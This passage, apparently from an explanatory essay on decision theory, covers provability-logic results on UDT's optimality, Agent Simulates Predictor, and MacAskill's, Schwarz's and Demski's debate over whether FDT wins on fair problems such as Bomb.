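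This agent takes action 1 in her own evil problem, but her axioms can't prove that she will. If they did, they would also prove "if I take action 2, I get the good outcome", because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. She would find this proof and take action 2, so the axioms would have proved something false. A similar argument shows that they can't prove she takes action 2. She therefore finds no proof that either action leads to the good outcome, and takes action 1, which provably leads to the bad one. Action 2 would lead to the good outcome, but her axioms are too weak to prove it.

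Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that would let UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. In such a problem each action has exactly one outcome, so one can add a true list of each action's outcome to the agent's axioms. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, so its search will stop there unless it stops earlier.

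Her search can't stop earlier. If it did, she would have proved that some other action leads to an outcome at least as good, and she would take that action. Because her axioms are true, she would get that outcome. It can't be better than the best available outcome. If it were equally good, the action would have to come before the best action in her list, which is impossible if we choose the first of the best actions at the start of the proof.

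Every problem has an axiom that works for it, but the axiom has to vary with the problem. UDT with an added axiom is still a theory in the framework, so it has its own evil problem, which would take another axiom to overcome. The axiom in the proof also helps the agent a great deal, since it specifies what each action leads to. Yudkowsky assumed that Gloria had the same information.

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version that needs less information, and Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. On any provably extensional problem, UDT does at least as well as a given rival if UDT's axioms can prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. Because the problem is extensional, the UDT agent can then prove that copying the rival would get her the same outcome, so her search stops at that outcome or a better one. This suggests that a rival who beats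 UDT on an extensional problem does so by knowing something the UDT agent doesn't, not by using the same knowledge better.

A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a further simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, in which the agent needs only a strong enough axiom about consistency, not one about the particular problem or rival. The weakest such axiom is ¬□⊥, which means that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction. A stronger one is ¬□□⊥, which means that it doesn't even prove that it proves a contradiction, and adding more boxes gives still stronger axioms. For UDT's own evil problem, ¬□⊥ is enough. Some finite number of boxes is enough for any given problem, but the number needed has no upper limit across problems.

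### Predictors who rely on proof

These results cover predictors who find out what an agent will do by running her algorithm. A predictor who instead acts on what she can *prove* about the agent may treat two agents differently even though they do the same thing. Suppose she gives the good outcome to an agent if and only if the axioms prove that the agent takes action 1, so that *P*(*a*) = □*a*. Compare two agents:

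- Agent ⊤ always takes action 1.
- Agent ¬□⊥ takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and action 2 otherwise.

Peano arithmetic is consistent, so both agents take action 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that agent ⊤ takes action 1. To prove the same about the other agent, it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Agent ⊤ therefore gets the good outcome and the other agent gets the bad one, so the problem is not extensional.

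A follow-up to Fallenstein's work showed that UDT's guarantee doesn't extend to predictors that rely on proofs about the agent's action, using a pair of problems that Herreshoff helped to find. One problem gives the good outcome if the axioms prove that the agent takes action 1, and the other gives it if they prove that she takes action 2. Each is trivial on its own, since an agent who always takes the required action succeeds, but no theory in the framework succeeds in both.

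To succeed in both, a theory would have to provably recommend different actions in the two problems. If the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove every statement a theory checks, so the theory couldn't tell the problems apart and would recommend the same action in both. A proof that it recommends different actions would therefore amount to a proof that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel's theorem again rules out. Giving the agent more axioms doesn't help, because the predictor must still prove what the agent does from the predictor's own axioms. This failure is partly due to the framework, in which a theory can distinguish the two problems only by what is provable about them, whereas a human agent could tell them apart by reading the instructions.

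*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) described several obstacles to defining a best agent in a related setting, where programs read one another's code and cooperate if they can prove certain statements. Arbital's broadest class of fair problems nevertheless includes such problems.

### Agent simulates predictor

An agent can also lose by having too much computing power, as in "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem described by Gary Drescher. The predictor knows only which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has, and doesn't simulate the agent in detail. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

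The agent runs this simulation and learns what the predictor did. She now treats the contents of box B as a fact that doesn't depend on her choice, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor, who can work out in general terms that such an agent will reason this way, leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent who couldn't run the simulation would have treated the prediction as depending on her choice, taken one box and got the million.

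A formal model of Slepnev's shows that the outcome depends on the strength of each party's axioms as well as on computing power. If the agent can search through more proofs and the predictor has stronger axioms, she can calculate a great deal about the predictor but can't prove that its axioms are even consistent. She takes both boxes, and box B is empty. If they swap, her stronger axioms let her prove that the predictor's conclusions are true. She can then prove that box B is full if and only if she takes one box, so she takes one box and gets the million.

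Wei Dai thinks the problem captures something about real bargaining, and gives a game as an example. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human who knows that her opponent follows UDT and can predict her choice, so she writes down 9. The opponent foresees this and writes down 1, since anything higher would pay nothing. The human gets $9 and her opponent gets only $1, despite being the better predictor.

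In a post indexed under LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, Chris Leong asked whether that problem is fair. Leong was inclined to accept that Newcomb's problem is fair, but in Agent Simulates Predictor the predictor may be wrong about an agent whose algorithm is too complex for her. Two agents might both take one box, one after a simple argument and the other after a huge calculation, and the predictor might foresee only the first agent's choice. Slepnev agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, including one in provability logic, and the problem fits none of them.

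Jessica Taylor replied that it does look fair if one imagines a long series of such problems, in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. An agent who keeps following the same policy will eventually become predictable, whatever her code, so only her policy matters. Dai saw no reason to define fairness in a way that excludes a problem some theory might solve, and preferred to judge theories by the problems agents will really meet. Leong suspected that a theory that does well on this problem must do badly on others. Dai answered that if different theories suit the two kinds of problem, an agent could first work out which kind she faces and then apply the right theory.

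Diffractor's *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* offers some support for Dai's view that the problem is solvable. It describes a theory that handles a repeated version of the problem correctly. An agent who follows it compares what simple strategies would earn, learns that "always take one box" earns the million, and copies that strategy. But she can consider only a finite list of models of her environment, and she still loses to the rule "always take the plain box" in the problem with the shiny box.

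## What winning on fair problems shows about a decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares use fair problems to argue for FDT. Their argument has three premises:

1. We should judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers obtain.
2. Only fair problems count in this comparison.
3. On fair problems, followers of FDT do at least as well as followers of rival theories, and sometimes better.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), posted on LessWrong, the philosopher William MacAskill objects to each premise of the argument that FDT is the better theory.

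### Right acts and good procedures

MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging theories by utility, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of which acts are right with the question of which procedure an agent should use to choose her acts. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she will play better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than if she thinks only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing, and still advise people to follow rules such as "almost never lie".

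CDT and EDT are standards for judging which acts are right. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure would earn an agent the most over her lifetime, and then counting an act as right if it fits that procedure. On this reading, the million that one-boxers win in Newcomb's problem shows that FDT is a profitable procedure to have. A causal theorist can accept this and still hold that two-boxing is the right act.

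MacAskill prefers a view he calls global CDT, on which the right act, disposition, rule or anything else one might evaluate is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under global CDT, defecting is the right act, but a cooperator may be the right sort of person to be, for example if other people can tell who is a cooperator. MacAskill would likewise say that Parfit's hitchhiker acts rightly if she refuses to pay once she is in town, but that she should have been the sort of person who pays.

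Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments, replies that separating the two questions doesn't answer the argument. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should pick the best acts. CDT fails this test because, in many of the problems Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a follower of CDT who could choose a procedure for later use would choose FDT, while a follower of FDT would keep FDT. MacAskill can accept this mismatch. He points out that learning that utilitarianism is true may make some people worse at producing wellbeing, and he doesn't think this refutes utilitarianism. So Demski's point counts against CDT only if a standard for right acts must also be, by that same standard, the best procedure to follow.

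Greene defends a closer link between rationality and winning. He calls a decision theory "success-first" if it is justified by how well its followers do, rather than by axioms or a particular account of expected utility. Greene thinks that among agents with the same goals, equal ability, equally accurate beliefs and equal luck, those who tend to do best are the most rational, since it would be odd if rationality itself made an agent do worse. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist, who judges a drug by whether patients recover.

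EDT's success in Newcomb's problem is not enough by this standard. In the "transparent" version, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. Followers of EDT and CDT then take both boxes, and they usually find box B empty. A follower of FDT takes only box B even when she can see the million in it, so the million is usually there.

Under Greene's standard, however, not every such win counts in a theory's favor. In the standard's causal form, the experiment begins when the agent can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect the prediction. Greene thinks the experiment would then test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. FDT has no such cut-off, so some of its followers' winnings would earn it no credit. Greene leaves open whether FDT meets his standard and suspects that no theory is best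 in every suitable experiment.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) keeps the unusual recommendations but attributes them to something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration from outside decision theory. A hitchhiker who pays in town would be cooperating with the self who needed the lift. If this explanation is right, her survival is evidence for honouring such commitments but doesn't show that CDT is wrong about decisions.

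### Why leave unfair problems out?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill answers that his reaction would depend on the world she lives in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed another theory.

The restriction to fair problems is meant to exclude worlds like this. Greene adopts a similar restriction, "theory-extensionality", which requires that the conditions for reward or punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. He compares a theory whose followers are killed by a demon to a flu treatment whose recipients are all poisoned. The placebo group does better, but we learn nothing from this about whether the treatment cures flu. In the same way, the burnings would show that being known as a follower of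 FDT is dangerous, not that FDT chooses badly.

MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares neither define the class of fair problems nor explain why it matters. Fallenstein defines the class using provability logic, but every theory loses on some problem that is fair by that definition. Defenders of FDT therefore still need a definition that makes their third premise true.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to a critical post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, offers a reason for ignoring unfair problems. Give each problem a weight, and score a theory by the weighted total of its followers' winnings. For every being who rewards followers of CDT, one can imagine another who rewards followers of FDT in the same way:

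| Problem | Follower of FDT gets | Follower of CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| "Revenge": $1,000,000 for those who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| "Apology": $1,000,000 for those who would one-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Prize for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Prize for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

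In both Revenge and Apology, the agent is also offered $1,000, which everyone takes. If these two problems have equal weight, they cancel out, and so do the two prizes. That leaves only Newcomb's problem, where FDT leads by $999,000.

Reversing the rule in Newcomb's problem produces no such cancellation. If the predictor filled box B for people expected to take both boxes, followers of either theory would take both and get $1,001,000. A follower of FDT can adapt to a rule only if it depends on her choices rather than on which theory she follows.

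The weak point is the assumption of equal weights. In a world that burns followers of FDT but not followers of CDT, the unfair problems don't cancel out. The argument gives us a reason to ignore unfair problems only if we have no idea which ones exist.

### The problems agents will really meet

One could instead weight each problem by how likely agents are to face it. MacAskill thinks the best procedure would then resemble none of the standard theories. He himself follows rough rules of thumb rather than any of these theories, because no human brain could do the calculations at every moment. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, claims that decision rules rarely disagree, and that one can often deal with the cases where they do by changing other parts of the problem's description.

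Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He agrees that Newcomb's problem practically never arises. He grants that problems such as blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma are more common, but says we can deal with them by changing what an agent cares about.

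He gives the example of a prisoner and her clone. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she has no reason to confess. If the clone stays silent, her own silence reduces their total sentence from ten years to two, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. CDT therefore allows her to stay silent.

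A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to compare theories, because the caring prisoner and the selfish one want different things. It is weaker if the aim is to build an agent that does well.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that problems like the hitchhiker's occur in everyday life. An employer may hire someone only if she expects him not to slack off, and people constantly reveal the rules they live by. But Yudkowsky did not count the real-life hitchhiker's problem as decision-determined, because a driver also responds to things like blushing. One commenter doubts that FDT would recommend paying a human driver, because the driver reads faces and doesn't run the passenger's algorithm. So it is unclear whether the most realistic examples are fair, or whether FDT has an advantage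 in them.

### What FDT recommends

We can't say that FDT wins until we know what its followers would do. They must ask what would happen if their decision function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of how to answer this. MacAskill sees a more basic problem. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means "positive", but different algorithms if it means "negative". He thinks there is no fact about which algorithm a machine is running beyond how we interpret its symbols, and so no further fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. Demski agrees that the problem is serious but thinks every decision theory must eventually face it.

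MacAskill also describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. The predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so a follower of FDT takes both boxes. MacAskill counts this against FDT, because one-boxing was supposed to be its appeal. But the payoff here depends on nationality, and an English one-boxer would get nothing. The problem therefore isn't fair, and several commenters think two-boxing is plainly correct.

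Even where FDT's advice is clearer, FDT can still lose on a problem that looks fair. Schwarz and one of his readers worked out an example in which Fred walks Alice's dog on Monday. Alice, who has just read the paper on FDT, pays him $20 if FDT would advise him to give back $9 on Friday, and $10 if it would not. On Friday she explains this and asks for the $9. If Fred follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10 and hands over the $9, whereas if he follows CDT, he keeps the $20. Alice's rule doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows, and anyone who refuses keeps the same sum. Like drnickbone's problems, the example makes one theory's advice part of the problem's setup.

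### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection uses a problem called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, which will burn him slowly to death if he takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated him to see which box he would take, and put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right and nothing there if she predicted Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right and planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so he has no reputation to protect.

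Suppose the simulation shows what he would do on seeing the bomb and the note. His policy for that situation determines his chances:

| On seeing the bomb, he would take | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong (once in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb; he takes Left for free | Bomb; he burns to death |
| Right | Bomb; he pays $100 | No bomb; he takes Left for free |

Bomb is fair by the usual definition. The agent's beliefs are accurate, and his chances depend only on what he does and would do, whatever his reasons. Left is also the better policy on average, unless he considers death worse than losing $10²⁶. It carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, while the other policy costs $100 almost every time. FDT therefore recommends Left.

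In the case MacAskill describes, however, the unlikely error has already happened. The agent can see the bomb, and if he follows FDT he burns to death to save $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. MacAskill takes the case to show that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the most utility.

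A commenter who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers with a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 or loses $1, but a good predictor pays the $2 only if she predicts that he would pay the $1 after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average. An agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay once he had lost, so he never collects anything. Parfit's hitchhiker would also break the principle by paying. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore accept these losses. A defender of MacAskill's global CDT does accept them, since on that theory refusing to pay is the right act even though willingness to pay is the better disposition.

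Whether FDT wins in Bomb depends on when the problem begins. The follower of FDT does best on average if it begins before the prediction. But if it begins when the agent already sees the bomb, everyone who takes Left dies, while those who take Right lose $100. This shorter problem is also fair, and even action-determined. Yudkowsky himself argued that nobody outperforms a follower of CDT on action-determined problems.

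### Demski's reply

Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a "construction", a well-specified way in which agents come to be in that situation. The construction supplies a prior, the probabilities of the possible situations before the agent observes anything. Demski judges a policy by its expected utility under this prior. By that measure UDT is optimal, and he takes FDT to aim at the same result. The agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost, so its loss doesn't show that its policy was bad.

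MacAskill answers that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this measure, and that it isn't a good one. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He says the prior favours avocado, though you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the prior ranks policies, and that it ranks "choose whichever I turn out to like" above "always choose avocado", so updateless agents can use what they learn.

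This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb. Your taste in sandwiches affects no prediction, so the best policy is to do what is best given what you now know. In Bomb, the best policy requires an act that the agent knows will kill him. Demski's measure evaluates the policy as a gamble, but it doesn't give an agent who has already lost the gamble a reason to keep following the policy.

### What does the simulated agent see?

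As another commenter on his post notes, MacAskill's description also doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If he sees none, he will take Left, and the predictor will almost always leave Left empty. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. He can take Right without affecting the prediction, so UDT recommends Right, as MacAskill does.

If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real agent can't tell from what he sees whether he is the simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) concludes that MacAskill is wrong to say that a follower of FDT who takes Left knows he will burn. He may be in the simulation, where taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the bomb out.

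But this doesn't quite justify Left. The commenter on MacAskill's post points out that an agent who cares only about himself would still take Right. If he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference to him, and if he is real, Left kills him. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". People plausibly have such values, so this is a limitation if UDT is meant for humans.

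A reader of the 2025 post also asks what happens if the predictor studies the agent's brain instead of simulating him. The agent then has little reason to think he might be a simulation, but FDT still seems to recommend Left, because the prediction depends on how he decides. Uncertainty about being simulated can make Left easier to accept in some versions of Bomb, but FDT's reason for choosing it doesn't depend on that uncertainty.

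### More utility by whose measure?

Finally, MacAskill argues that "FDT obtains more utility" begs the question. CDT, EDT and FDT are all rules for maximising expected utility, but each defines expected utility differently, so each does best by its own definition.

Schwarz finds the same difficulty in the definition of fairness, which requires the outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If "depend" means that her behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would be different if she acted differently, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

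Counting money or lives avoids the dispute over expected utility, but one still has to decide which agents to compare. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Followers of FDT refuse to pay, so they are rarely blackmailed, but those who are blackmailed are ruined. Followers of CDT pay, so they are blackmailed more often and lose $1 each time. Followers of FDT may do better over the whole population, even though followers of CDT do better among people who are blackmailed.

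Schwarz would test theories on a wide range of decision problems, ignoring how the agent came to face each one. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. He admits he can't prove his test is the more adequate one.
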